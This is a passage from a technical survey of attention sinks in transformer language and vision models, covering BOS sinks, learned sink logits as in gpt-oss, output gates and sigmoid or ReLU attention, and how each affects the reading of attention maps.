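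However, the small vector that remains has a consistent direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors of later tokens have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another and about −0.2 with the first token's value vector. Attention to the sink therefore adds a small component opposite to a direction that the other tokens share.

This changes how the length of a head's output depends on the sink mass α. Let s be the length of the sink's value vector. Let κ be the length of the average of the other tokens' value vectors, using their renormalised weights, and let γ be the dot product of that average with the sink's value vector. Then

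‖output‖² = α²s² + 2α(1 − α)γ + (1 − α)²κ²

In a given head, κ and γ stay roughly constant from token to token, so the formula predicts the output's length from the sink mass alone. The length is smallest at

α = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + s²)

In the running example, the other tokens average to (0.8, 0.8), so κ² is 1.28, γ is −0.08 and s² is 0.01. The output is shortest when BOS has about 94 percent of the weight, where its length is 0.066, compared with 0.1 when BOS has all the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show a head in Llama 3.1 8B whose output is also shortest at a sink mass well below one. The implicit gate, one minus the sink mass, is therefore only an approximate measure of how active a head is.

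They attribute the intermediate minimum to the sink's opposing direction, but the formula can produce one without opposition. If the BOS vector in the example were perpendicular to the average of the others, the minimum would still occur short of full attention to BOS, at about 99 percent. Opposition moves the minimum to a lower attention weight and makes the cancellation stronger.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that this cancellation removes a kind of noise. Softmax can't reduce weights to zero, so a head gives many tokens small weights. Because these tokens' value vectors partly agree, their small contributions add up along the shared direction. In the running example, setting the value of BOS to zero leaves an output of (0.08, 0.08), which points exactly along the average of the other three value vectors. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also set the sink's value to zero in a real head.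 Its short outputs had pointed away from the shared direction or at right angles to it, but after the change they all fell within the narrow cone around that direction that contains 90 percent of ordinary value vectors.

The change also affects predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This is good evidence that the model uses the vector, but weaker evidence that it does so for suppression, because shrinking the vector weakens all its effects, including any unrelated to its opposing direction. A more specific test would turn the vector at right angles to the other value vectors while keeping its length.

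### Does the sink's value matter or not?

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports that zeroing the first token's value in every head causes a negligible loss, and takes this as evidence that models shrink the value so that the sink does nothing. The paper tested two Qwen3 models on nine benchmarks, including the multiple-choice test MMLU.

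| First token's value | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, average | Qwen3-14B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.36 | 75.42 | 66.91 | 79.05 |
| Zero in all heads | 64.10 | 50.27 | 65.90 | 74.67 |
| Zero only in heads with average sink mass above 0.75 | 70.38 | 75.46 | 67.09 | 79.05 |

"Negligible" fairly describes the average for the 14B model but not the results for the 8B model. Random guessing would score about 25 percent on MMLU, so the 8B model lost half of its advantage over chance on that test, but its score on the GSM8K maths problems barely changed, from 87.64 to 87.57.

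The all-heads result therefore agrees with Cunningham and Muça Cirone, who also changed the value in every head of the layers they studied. The two experiments can't be compared exactly, though. One measured Llama's perplexity, which registers small changes in the probability of every token, while the other mostly measured Qwen's benchmark accuracy, which changes only when an answer does. The Qwen experiment also zeroed the value after the model had stored the prompt's keys and values, so it may have affected less of the computation.

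Limiting the change to heads with a high sink mass removed the loss in both Qwen models. This suggests that the first token's value matters mainly in heads that attend to it less, perhaps because its value vector is longer there or because those heads use it for something other than a no-op. The result doesn't rule out suppression in the high-sink heads, since small changes to their outputs could raise perplexity without changing many answers. Repeating the Llama experiment on high-sink heads alone would show whether perplexity rises.

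Removing entire heads is a less informative test. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text, and tested whether it still described sights and sounds correctly. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised the overall result by 1.36 percentage points, and removing one with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91. Yoo and colleagues infer that the sinks' value vectors carry useful information. But a head with a sink score of 0.78 still gives 22 percent of its attention to other tokens, and removing the head removes their contribution too. The experiment shows that a high sink score doesn't make a head dispensable, which would be true even if every sink were a no-op.

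Yoo and colleagues also removed attention to the sinks by zeroing the largest coordinate of the sinks' keys. Accuracy on the video benchmark DailyOmni fell from 54.1 to 48.6 percent in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 51.7 to 37.8 percent in SALMONN2+. These drops fit the no-op account and the alternatives equally well, because removing attention to a sink hurt performance in both toy tasks.

### Sinks that tag tokens

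A sink can also convey information through which tokens attend to it, even if its value vector never changes. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head tags them by adding the same vector to each. The tag stays in the tokens' residual streams, where later layers can use it to identify the group.

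Their main example is a head in layer 3 of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium language model. On one prompt, this head had two sinks, and different tokens attended to each. The head's outputs formed two clusters depending on which sink a token had attended to, and similar clusters were still visible in layer 17. The sinks appear as two stripes in the head's attention map, and someone who deleted both as meaningless would lose the information about which tokens were grouped together.

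Zhang and colleagues also construct a small model that uses a tag to average the numbers after a separator placed somewhere in a list. The model represents each number x as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −S), where S is large.

In the first layer, every number after the separator attends almost entirely to the separator. The separator's value vector is (0, S), so these numbers become roughly (x, S − 1). Numbers before the separator can't attend to it and keep a small second coordinate. The separator also attends to itself, but the added S cancels its own −S. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large second coordinate and averages their first coordinates. As S grows, the output approaches the correct average.

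The sink in this model gives the second layer information about which numbers to use, but not about the numbers themselves. Its value vector is the same for every input, so swapping in the value from another sequence would change nothing. The swap test in the vision transformers has the same limitation. It can show that the content of a broadcast is constant, but it can't rule out that the pattern of tokens receiving it carries information.

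Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that averaging requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that one particular choice of weights solves the task this way. The later conference version, *Attention Sinks*, claims only that the mechanism can solve a minimal problem and emerges when a model is trained on that problem. It also reports that classifiers trained on the tags can recover meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The tags therefore contain this information, but the model may not use it.

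Zhang and colleagues think the no-op and bias accounts describe the sink on the first token, while tagging describes sinks that appear later and depend on the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, also finds that some later sinks differ fundamentally from the BOS sink, whereas previous studies had found later sinks that behaved much like it. A stripe at BOS is therefore more likely to be a no-op than a stripe at a comma halfway through the text.

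### What to check before ignoring a sink column

The quickest check is to compare the length of the sink's value vector with the lengths of the others in the same head. A ratio above about 0.5 means the column probably represents a real contribution. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* likewise recommends looking for high attention with a short value vector, and allows for several such tokens in one head.

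A low ratio does not guarantee a no-op, because the sink's weight can make up for its short vector. In the running example, the ratio is about 0.09, well inside the no-op range, but the weighted BOS vector has length 0.09, close to the 0.11 of the other tokens' combined contribution. Whether attention to the sink is effectively a no-op depends on how these two weighted contributions compare, and on how the head's whole output compares with that of the other heads in its layer. If the head's output is tiny compared with theirs, a change in its direction may have little effect on the model.

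Testing any claim about what the model relies on requires setting the sink's value to zero in the heads under study, then measuring both perplexity and task accuracy. The choice of heads matters because zeroing the value in all heads lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by 25 points, while zeroing it in only the high-sink heads didn't lower the score. If zeroing does hurt performance, swapping in the sink's value from another text shows whether its content depends on the input. BOS doesn't need this swap test because its value can't change between texts.

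If a head has more than one sink, or only some tokens attend to its sink, it is also worth checking whether the tokens that attend to each sink form separate groups in later layers. When a sink passes all these checks, an analyst can leave its column out of a list of the tokens that shape the output. Its sink mass should still appear beside the map, because it shows roughly how active the head was at each token.

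## A learned sink in the softmax denominator

An ordinary sink needs these checks because it is a token, with a value vector that the head adds to its output. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in which every attention head also has a sink that takes up attention weight but isn't a token. This sink has no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output.

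### The sink logit

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the sink as a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax. Written out, the weight that token i gives to token j is

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(score(i, k)))

where b is the sink logit, a single number that each head learns during training. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers of 64 heads, so it has 2,304 sink logits among its 117 billion parameters. DeepSeek (2026) uses the same formula in its V4 models and points out that a head's total attention can then fall almost to zero.

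According to *Heads of Security* (2026), which adds trainable gates to the attention in gpt-oss, the model appends the sink logit to the row of scores, applies the softmax, discards the sink's share, and multiplies the remaining weights, without rescaling them, by the value vectors.

In ordinary softmax, four tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 0.25, however low the scores are. With a sink logit of 0, they each get almost exactly 0.25 if they all score 10, but only about 0.00005 if they all score -10. A head can therefore stay idle by giving every token a low score, without needing one token that outscores the rest.

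### The gate inside the formula

The sink logit acts as a gate on an ordinary attention head. To see this, let LSE(i), the log-sum-exp, be the logarithm of the summed exponentials of token i's scores:

LSE(i) = log Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

The real tokens account for exp(LSE(i)) of the denominator and the sink for exp(b). The implicit gate, one minus the sink mass, is the tokens' share:

gate(i) = exp(LSE(i)) / (exp(LSE(i)) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − LSE(i))) = sigmoid(LSE(i) − b)

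The sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when LSE(i) equals b. Each token's weight is its ordinary softmax weight times the gate, so the head's output is its ordinary output times the gate.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* derives this result. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) independently proves the same identity and notes that the gate doesn't change how the tokens rank. The identity is exact with a sink logit but only approximate with a BOS sink.

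Suppose a sink logit replaces BOS in the running example and absorbs the same 90 percent of the weight. "The", "cat" and "sat" keep weights of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, which sum to 0.1, and the output is (0.08, 0.08) instead of (−0.01, 0.08). This is exactly a tenth of (0.8, 0.8), the output with no sink. The log-sum-exp of the three token scores must be about 2.2 below the sink logit, since sigmoid(−2.2) is about 0.1. If all three scores rose by 2.2, the gate would rise to 0.5 and the output would grow to (0.4, 0.4) without changing direction, whereas with BOS as the sink, changing the sink mass also changed the output's direction.

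The value vectors of ordinary tokens still affect how much each token contributes to the output. In the example, the contribution weights are now 0.125 for "The", 0.75 for "cat" and 0.125 for "sat", while the renormalised attention weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The attention weight understates the contribution of "cat" because its value vector is longer than the others and points in the same direction as the output. A sink logit removes one source of error from the attention map, but leaves the mismatch between weight and contribution that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured among ordinary tokens.

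The gate is also an imperfect measure of relevance, because the log-sum-exp grows with the number of tokens. If b is 7 and every token is irrelevant, with a score of 0, the gate is about 0.08 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.90 for one of 10,000. A single token with a score of 9.2 would also open the gate to 0.90. An open gate can therefore mean one strong match or thousands of weak ones, and only the attention pattern within the row distinguishes them. A BOS sink has the same problem if its score stays fixed. Trained heads may compensate by giving irrelevant tokens very low scores, but comparisons of gates between short and long texts need care.

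### Two ways to plot the head

Anyone who plots a head with a sink logit must choose between two maps. The raw map shows the weights that multiply the value vectors, so the row for "sat" reads 0.02, 0.06, 0.02. Each row sums to its gate, and a pale row means the head gave little weight to any token. But pale rows are hard to read. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, weights of 0.02 and 0.06 look almost the same, although one is three times the other.

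The renormalised map divides each row by its gate and shows 0.2, 0.6, 0.2. This makes the preference for "cat" obvious, but the map no longer shows how active the head is, as also happens when an analyst deletes a BOS column. In a nearly inactive head, tiny differences between the scores of irrelevant tokens can look like a meaningful pattern. A map of raw weights can mislead in the same way if the plotting software stretches the colour scale to fit the largest cell in each map, because a head that is idle throughout the text then looks as vivid as an active one.

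The two maps differ by one factor per row, so showing the renormalised map with the gate in a separate strip beside it loses no information. Another option is to keep the sink's share as an extra, labelled column. The row is then 0.90, 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, as it was with BOS, but the reader knows that the first weight doesn't multiply a value vector.

The choice between raw and renormalised weights also affects whether a head seems to have a sink among its tokens. Suppose that at every position the sink logit takes 90 percent of the weight, BOS takes 8 percent and the other tokens share 2 percent. BOS then scores 0.08 in the raw map, below the usual sink threshold of 0.3, but 0.8 in the renormalised map, well above it. Studies of leftover sinks therefore need to state which weights they used.

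Standard attention software doesn't return either map by default. Fused routines such as FlashAttention, which combine the steps of attention to save time and memory, don't expose the weights. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* explains that extracting them requires a slower, unfused mode.

The gate is much easier to obtain, because FlashAttention already computes the log-sum-exp (LSE). The paper's implementation runs the standard routine on the real tokens and multiplies each head's output by sigmoid(LSE − b), which reproduces the sink logit's effect exactly. Each head's importance is then scored by its average gate. To get only part of a map, an analyst can compute each renormalised weight from the stored queries and keys as exp(score(i, j) − LSE(i)), then multiply it by the gate to get the raw weight.

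### Changes in the maps and in the geometry

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares example attention maps from ordinary models with maps from models that have a sink logit or an output gate. The inputs are 2,000-token samples from LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. Only the ordinary models' maps have the first-token stripe.

Beside each map, the paper plots the head's queries and keys in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the ordinary models, the queries cluster near the first token's key, and the keys of other tokens lie far from it. In the redesigned models, the first token's key has no special position, and the queries and keys are more spread out.

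According to the paper, an ordinary head has to keep most queries close to the first token's key for the sink to work. This leaves the queries little room to vary, which compresses the differences between other tokens' scores and makes the relevant tokens harder to pick out, especially in long texts. If this explanation is right, the redesigned heads would have more informative attention maps even after an analyst deleted the first column, because their weights among ordinary tokens would be more selective. Value-weighting an ordinary model's maps couldn't recover that advantage.

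The evidence for this is mostly visual. The plots show selected heads, so they don't establish how common either pattern is. They also show only two dimensions, which may capture a small part of how queries and keys vary (a gpt-oss head has 64 dimensions). Queries that cluster in one respect can still differ in the directions that separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. A stronger test would measure, across all heads, how well the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens separate once the sink is excluded.

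The paper also compares matched models trained from scratch. Those with a sink logit scored slightly higher on average across ten benchmarks, with 40.31 versus 39.54 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and 46.35 versus 45.46 percent at 2 billion. This fits the geometric account, but the improvement could have other causes, and benchmark scores don't measure how faithful a model's attention maps are.

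### First-token sinks that remain

Some heads still use the first token as a sink even when they have a sink logit. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used the same threshold to measure the share of heads in each layer that had a BOS sink. They still found BOS sinks in gpt-oss-20b, particularly in the middle layers.

The share rose and fell from one layer to the next. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this reflects the model's alternating design, in which every second layer lets a token attend only to a window of 128 tokens. Tokens beyond the first 128 can't attend to BOS in those layers, but they can in the others. A missing BOS stripe in a windowed layer is therefore poor evidence that the sink logit has replaced BOS, since the window rules out most of the stripe anyway.

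*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a similar mixture after testing a gpt-oss-style sink logit. The new sink absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, especially where the new sink received little weight. This may explain why the example maps in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* lack a stripe while whole layers of gpt-oss still contain BOS sinks. The sink logit also did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity, and MiniMax left it out of the final design.

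*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* acknowledges that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, though it gives no figures. In a head where this happens, sigmoid(LSE − b) can overstate how active the head is. If the sink logit takes 50 percent of the weight and the first token takes 40 percent, the gate is 0.5 even though the other tokens get only 10 percent. The paper proposes subtracting the weight of every sink-like component. An analyst would have to find these components by checking the lengths of value vectors.

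That check is hard to apply to DeepSeek-V4, where many columns of the map stand for compressed blocks of tokens. Once the first token leaves the sliding window of recent tokens, later tokens can reach it only through such a block. DeepSeek-V4 also uses the same vector as both key and value for each block and normalises it just before attention, so the vectors have similar lengths. This means a block can't easily have a near-zero value vector. If a block acts as a no-op, the output projection probably has to shrink its vector, and checking the length before that projection would miss this.

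### Is the missing value vector to blame?

BOS sinks remain in gpt-oss despite its learned sink logits. A sink logit lets a head stay idle, but it has no value vector, so the head can't use it to add a constant vector to its output. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues hypothesise that the model keeps using BOS to do this, with the help of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a sink token's residual stream.

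Ordinary models depend on something constant at their sinks. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found activations of about 2,557 and −1,507 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median coordinate was 0.2. When they set these massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left perplexity at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations, but hardly at all on how they vary between texts. The experiment doesn't show whether they matter because they add a constant vector or because they attract attention to a sink, since they affect both the key and the value.

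*KVSink* (2025) examines the values more directly and finds that, in each head, the sinks contribute a vector that points in nearly the same direction for every token. It takes this as confirmation that sinks act as biases. With a single sink, this result is guaranteed, and even with several, it doesn't show that the model uses the added vector.

A more useful test gives heads a sink that does have a value vector. Sun and colleagues added a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to each head. The sink's score is then the dot product of the query with k′, scaled as usual, and the output becomes

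output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × value(j) + weight(i, sink) × v′

They trained three versions of GPT-2: an ordinary one, one with a dedicated sink token, and one with these key-value biases. All three performed equally well, but only the version with key-value biases had no massive activations. This fits the hypothesis about gpt-oss. However, the experiment added a key and a value together, so we can't tell which mattered.

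Gu and colleagues separated the two in small language models trained on 5 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at each location.

| Added to each head | Sink on the addition | Sink on the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
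| Learned value only, added to every output | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

The learned key removed the first-token sink whether or not it had a value vector, and it removed massive activations in both cases. The last row is also a problem for the hypothesis. These heads had a constant vector to add to their outputs, yet they kept both the first-token sinks and the massive activations. (A head can't turn this vector down when it is active, as it can with a sink's value vector, so the two aren't fully interchangeable.)

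Gu and colleagues also paired the learned key with a fixed value vector along one coordinate. With this vector, 70.03 percent of heads used the added sink and 0.06 percent used the first token. With a vector 20 times as long, 1.51 percent used the added sink and 25.88 percent used the first token. Attending to the added sink puts more into the output when the vector is longer, so the shift back to the first token suggests that, in these models at least, the first-token sink serves mainly as a no-op.

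Su and colleagues count the learned-key experiments among the causal evidence that sinks act as implicit biases. But "bias" can mean either an extra score that absorbs attention or a constant vector added to the output. The experiment with a zero value vector supports the claim only in the first sense, and the hypothesis about gpt-oss depends on the second.

A sink logit also lacks a key, which may matter more than the missing value. With a learned key, the sink score depends on the query, while b is the same for every query. MIT HAN Lab notes this difference and describes the gpt-oss sink as the same for all tokens regardless of content. This is true of the logit, but the sink mass still varies with the other scores in the row.

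In principle, a model with a sink logit could imitate a learned key k′ by subtracting k′ from the key of every real token. Each real token's score would then fall by the learned key's score, and a sink with a constant score of 0 would give the same softmax as the learned key. However, gpt-oss rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so subtracting a fixed vector from the keys would not have the same effect everywhere. Using BOS may be an easier way to get a sink score that varies with the query.

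MIT HAN Lab reports an experiment that gives this alternative some support. It used a sink whose score and value were both fixed at zero, which is equivalent to a sink logit of 0. The model still needed several initial tokens to stay stable in streaming, which suggests that it still used them as sinks. Gu and colleagues' sink also had no value vector, but it had a learned key and fully replaced the first token. This suggests that the lack of a learned key explains the difference, although the two studies used different models and different tests.

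Adding both a key and a value doesn't always reduce massive activations either. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B models with key-value biases. The massive activations shrank in GPT-2, as Sun and colleagues had found, but not in LLaMA-1B. A missing value vector can't explain the massive activations in that LLaMA-1B model, because its biases included one.

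The proposed explanation for gpt-oss is therefore possible but poorly supported. One test would be to measure BOS's value vectors in the heads where BOS sinks remain. If those heads use BOS to add a constant vector, its weighted value vector should make up a substantial part of their output, and setting it to zero should harm predictions. A more decisive experiment would train otherwise identical models with a plain sink logit, a sink logit with a value vector, a learned key alone, and a learned key with a value vector. If the explanation is right, giving the sink logit a value vector should remove most of the BOS sinks.

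### What each variant does to the map

The variants differ in how much spare attention they move out of the token columns and in what an analyst still has to account for.

| Sink | Score varies with the query | Adds a vector to the output | What the token columns leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS in an ordinary model | Yes | Yes, usually a short one | Nothing, but the sink's stripe dominates |
| Sink logit | No | No | How much weight the sink took |
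| Learned key, zero value | Yes | No | How much weight the sink took |
| Learned key and value | Yes | Yes, of any length | The sink's weight and its contribution |

With a sink logit or a learned key whose value is zero, the token columns account for the head's whole output, as long as the analyst uses the raw weights. The learned key has worked better than the sink logit at removing the sink from the first column, but so far only in small models.

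Sun and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that key-value biases could make attention maps easier to interpret. These biases can clear the stripe from the token columns while leaving part of the output unexplained. In the running example, suppose a learned key takes 90 percent of the weight and has the value vector v′ = (−0.1, 0). The map shows the same 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 as it does with a sink logit. But the output is (−0.01, 0.08), as it was with BOS, and the map no longer has a column for the vector that cancelled the first coordinate. An analyst has to add that column back. The vector is easy to inspect, because it is a stored parameter that doesn't depend on the text.

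In gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4, a stripe on the first token needs more scrutiny than the same stripe in an ordinary model. The learned sink already lets heads stay idle, so it is less safe to assume that the first token is a no-op. Deleting its column could remove a real contribution, and checking for one still means looking at the value vectors.

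## Output gates and attention rows that need not sum to one

A sink logit lets a head lower its total attention, but this gate depends entirely on the scores in the row. Some newer models compute a gate separately and apply it to the head's output after the softmax. Others replace the softmax with a rule that doesn't require each row to sum to a fixed total. In language models, either change can remove most of the first-token stripe, but each changes what a cell of the attention map means.

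### The output gate

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 ways of adding gates to attention. The most effective position was directly after the softmax step, where the gate multiplies the head's output before the output projection. With one gate per head, the result is

gated output(i) = sigmoid(x(i) · w) × Σⱼ weight(i, j) × value(j)

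where x(i) is the attending token's normalised residual stream vector as it enters the layer, and w is a vector that the head learns. A per-channel gate replaces w with a matrix, so that every coordinate of the head's output has its own gate. In a model with 15 billion parameters, per-head gates added 1.6 million parameters and per-channel gates added 201 million.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* describes the gates in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as per-head. The two kinds of gate need different corrections, so it helps to check which kind a model's code uses before plotting its attention maps.

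An output gate doesn't change the softmax, so every row of the map still sums to one. In the running example, the row for "sat" without BOS is 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, and the head's output before the gate is (0.8, 0.8). A gate of 0.1 shrinks this to (0.08, 0.08), the same output that the sink logit gave. With the sink logit, however, the raw row was 0.02, 0.06, 0.02, and its low total showed that the head was nearly idle. The gated head's row is 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 whether the gate is 0.1 or 1, so you can't tell from the map alone whether the head is nearly idle or fully active.

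An output gate also has its own weights, so an analyst cannot recompute its values from the stored queries and keys alone. The analyst has to record the values while the model runs or compute them from the residual stream.

### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues measured how much attention the first token received under different gates. The models in the table have 15 billion parameters, use about 2.5 billion of them for each token, and trained on 400 billion tokens.

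| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Per-channel, on the head's output | 0.116 | 4.8 |
| Per-head, on the head's output | 0.172 | 7.3 |
| Per-channel, the same for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 |
| Per-channel, on the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7 |
| Per-channel, the same for all tokens | 0.335 | 36.4 |
| Per-channel, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1 |

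In layer 21, where the ordinary model had an especially strong sink, per-channel gates cut the first token's share from 83 to 4 percent.

Each of the less successful gates lacks something that a no-op needs. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't silence a head. A gate that is the same for all tokens can't silence a head for only some of them, and a gate that all heads share can't silence one head while another works. A gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token, so it shrinks that token's contribution by the same factor for every later token. In all these models, the first token kept roughly 30 percent of the attention or more, which is good evidence that their first-token sinks mainly kept individual heads idle for particular tokens. (According to the paper's text, shared gates and value gates don't reduce attention to the first token, but its figures show a fall of about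 a third.)

The size of the heads' outputs supports the same reading. Qiu and colleagues found that their average absolute value fell from 0.71 before the gate to 0.05 after it, close to the level in the ungated model. The gated heads therefore add about as much to the residual stream as ordinary heads do. Calculating their outputs from attention weights and value vectors without applying the gate would overestimate their average size about fourteenfold.

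These measurements cover only the first token, so they could miss sinks elsewhere in the text.

### Reading a gated head

For a per-head gate, multiplying each row by its gate gives the exact weights on the value vectors, which are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 in the example. The ranking of tokens within the row stays the same, so someone who only wants to know which token a head favoured for one query can skip this step.

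The gate matters when an analyst combines attention rows from different queries. Suppose one token receives 0.9 of the attention from each of ten queries whose gates are 0.01, and another receives 0.3 from each of ten other queries whose gates are 0.8. The first token's average attention is three times the second's. After each weight is multiplied by its gate, the averages are 0.009 and 0.24, so the second token's average is about 27 times the first's.

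Attention rows are also less trustworthy when the gate is nearly closed. The gate scales down the training signal that reaches the row, so training only weakly constrains the pattern there. An idle gated head may show an elaborate pattern that has almost no effect, whereas an idle head in an ordinary model usually shows a stripe at BOS, which experienced readers recognise.

A per-channel gate causes a harder problem, because it changes which part of each value vector gets through. Suppose the two coordinates in the running example are the head's two channels. With gates of 0.2 and 0, the output is (0.16, 0), and "The" supplies a quarter of it, "cat" three quarters and "sat" nothing. With gates of 0 and 0.2, the output is (0, 0.16), and "The" supplies nothing, "cat" three quarters and "sat" a quarter. In both cases the attention row is 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and the average gate is 0.1, so no single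 number per row can correct the map.

Value-based measures still work if they include the gate. To compute contribution weights, an analyst can map the output back through the output projection, multiply it by the gate once, and take dot products with the stored value vectors as before. Value-weighted attention takes more computation with a gate, because the length of a gated value vector depends on both the attending token and the attended one.

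Unlike a sink, a per-head output gate depends on one learned direction in the residual stream, so an analyst can study what turns a head on without looking at the rest of the text. But the gate can't respond directly to the tokens the head attends to. For example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is active when the previous token is an apostrophe, but it is in the first layer, where the current token's vector contains no information about the previous one. An output gate alone couldn't turn that head off at the right times, but a sink logit could, because the head's scores would be low when there was no apostrophe. In later layers, earlier heads can supply the missing information. Heads of this kind may account for some of the first-token attention that remains in gated models, but nobody appears to have checked.

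### Gating in a vision transformer

Gating did not reduce the number of sinks in every model. Fesser and colleagues trained four large vision transformers (ViT-L) on ImageNet for 50 epochs with LeJEPA, a method that learns from images without labels. One was ordinary, one had per-channel output gates, one had a "global pathway", and one had both.

The global pathway lets the model broadcast without a sink. In each layer, it computes one weighted average over all the tokens in the image and adds the result to every token, scaled by a gate that depends on the receiving token. A penalty during training discourages attention from broadcasting as well. The penalty measures how much of the attention update, in squared length, is common to all tokens.

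On the toy broadcast task, the penalty was essential to making the model use the alternative pathway. With the pathway alone, one token still received 91 percent of the attention in the second layer. Adding the penalty reduced this to 6 percent and barely changed the error.

Fesser and colleagues counted a head in the ViT-L models as having a sink when at least 90 percent of the tokens gave at least half of their attention to the same token. They sorted these sinks into no-ops and broadcasts by the length of the value vector. The table gives the average number of sinks per image over 1,984 images and the results of three tests of the models' final vectors. In each test, a linear classifier used these vectors to identify the object in an image (ImageNet) or to label its regions (ADE20K and VOC12).

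| Model | No-op sinks | Broadcast sinks | All sinks | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.602 | 0.212 | 0.601 |
| Output gates | 0.00 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 0.610 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.527 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.606 | 0.217 | 0.610 |

Gating removed the no-op sinks, but the total number of sinks rose more than eightfold. Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving heads an explicit way to stay idle shifts shared computation towards broadcasts. Both totals are small relative to the 368 heads counted. Even in the gated model, only about 1 percent of heads had a sink on a given image, so these maps had few stripes with or without gating.

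The rule can also misclassify sinks in gated models because it compares the lengths of value vectors before the gate acts. A gated head can stay idle without a short value vector, so it may attend to an ordinary token while its gate is closed. The rule would count this as a broadcast even though almost nothing reaches the residual stream. Some of the 3.80 broadcasts may be idle heads. Including the gate in the measurement, or setting the sinks' values to zero and checking for an effect, would show how many.

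The rise in broadcast-like sinks also appears under a stricter definition of a sink. When Fesser and colleagues required every token, rather than 90 percent of them, to give the sink at least half of its attention, the gated model had 1.56 broadcast-like sinks per image and the ordinary model had 0.02. The fall in no-op sinks depends on the looser definition, because under the stricter one the ordinary model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image.

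The effect of the pathway is less certain. Both models with the pathway also started training with a much larger scaling factor on each layer's output, so the drop from 3.80 to 0.53 may not be due to the pathway and penalty alone. Each design had only one training run, which also makes the small differences in test scores between the ordinary, gated and combined models hard to interpret. The model with the pathway but no gates did clearly worse on all three tests.

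The test scores measure how useful the final vectors are, and the counts measure how often a stripe appears, but neither measures how readable the attention maps are. A model with fewer stripes could be harder to read, because the pathway moves shared information out of the attention maps. An analyst would then need to examine the pathway's weights, which form one extra row per layer. These weights can be informative. In a version of the toy task, the largest weight in the second layer fell on the correct source token in 77 percent of examples.

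### Sigmoid and ReLU attention

Replacing the softmax removes the fixed total itself. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately:

weight(i, j) = sigmoid(score(i, j) + b)

where b is a bias that can keep the weights small. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens n:

weight(i, j) = max(0, score(i, j)) / n

If every score in a row is zero or negative, ReLU attention produces an all-zero row. The head then adds nothing to that token, and you can see this in the attention map without checking the value vectors. Sigmoid weights can get close to zero but never reach it. An all-zero ReLU row, however, looks the same whether the scores were just below zero or far below it.

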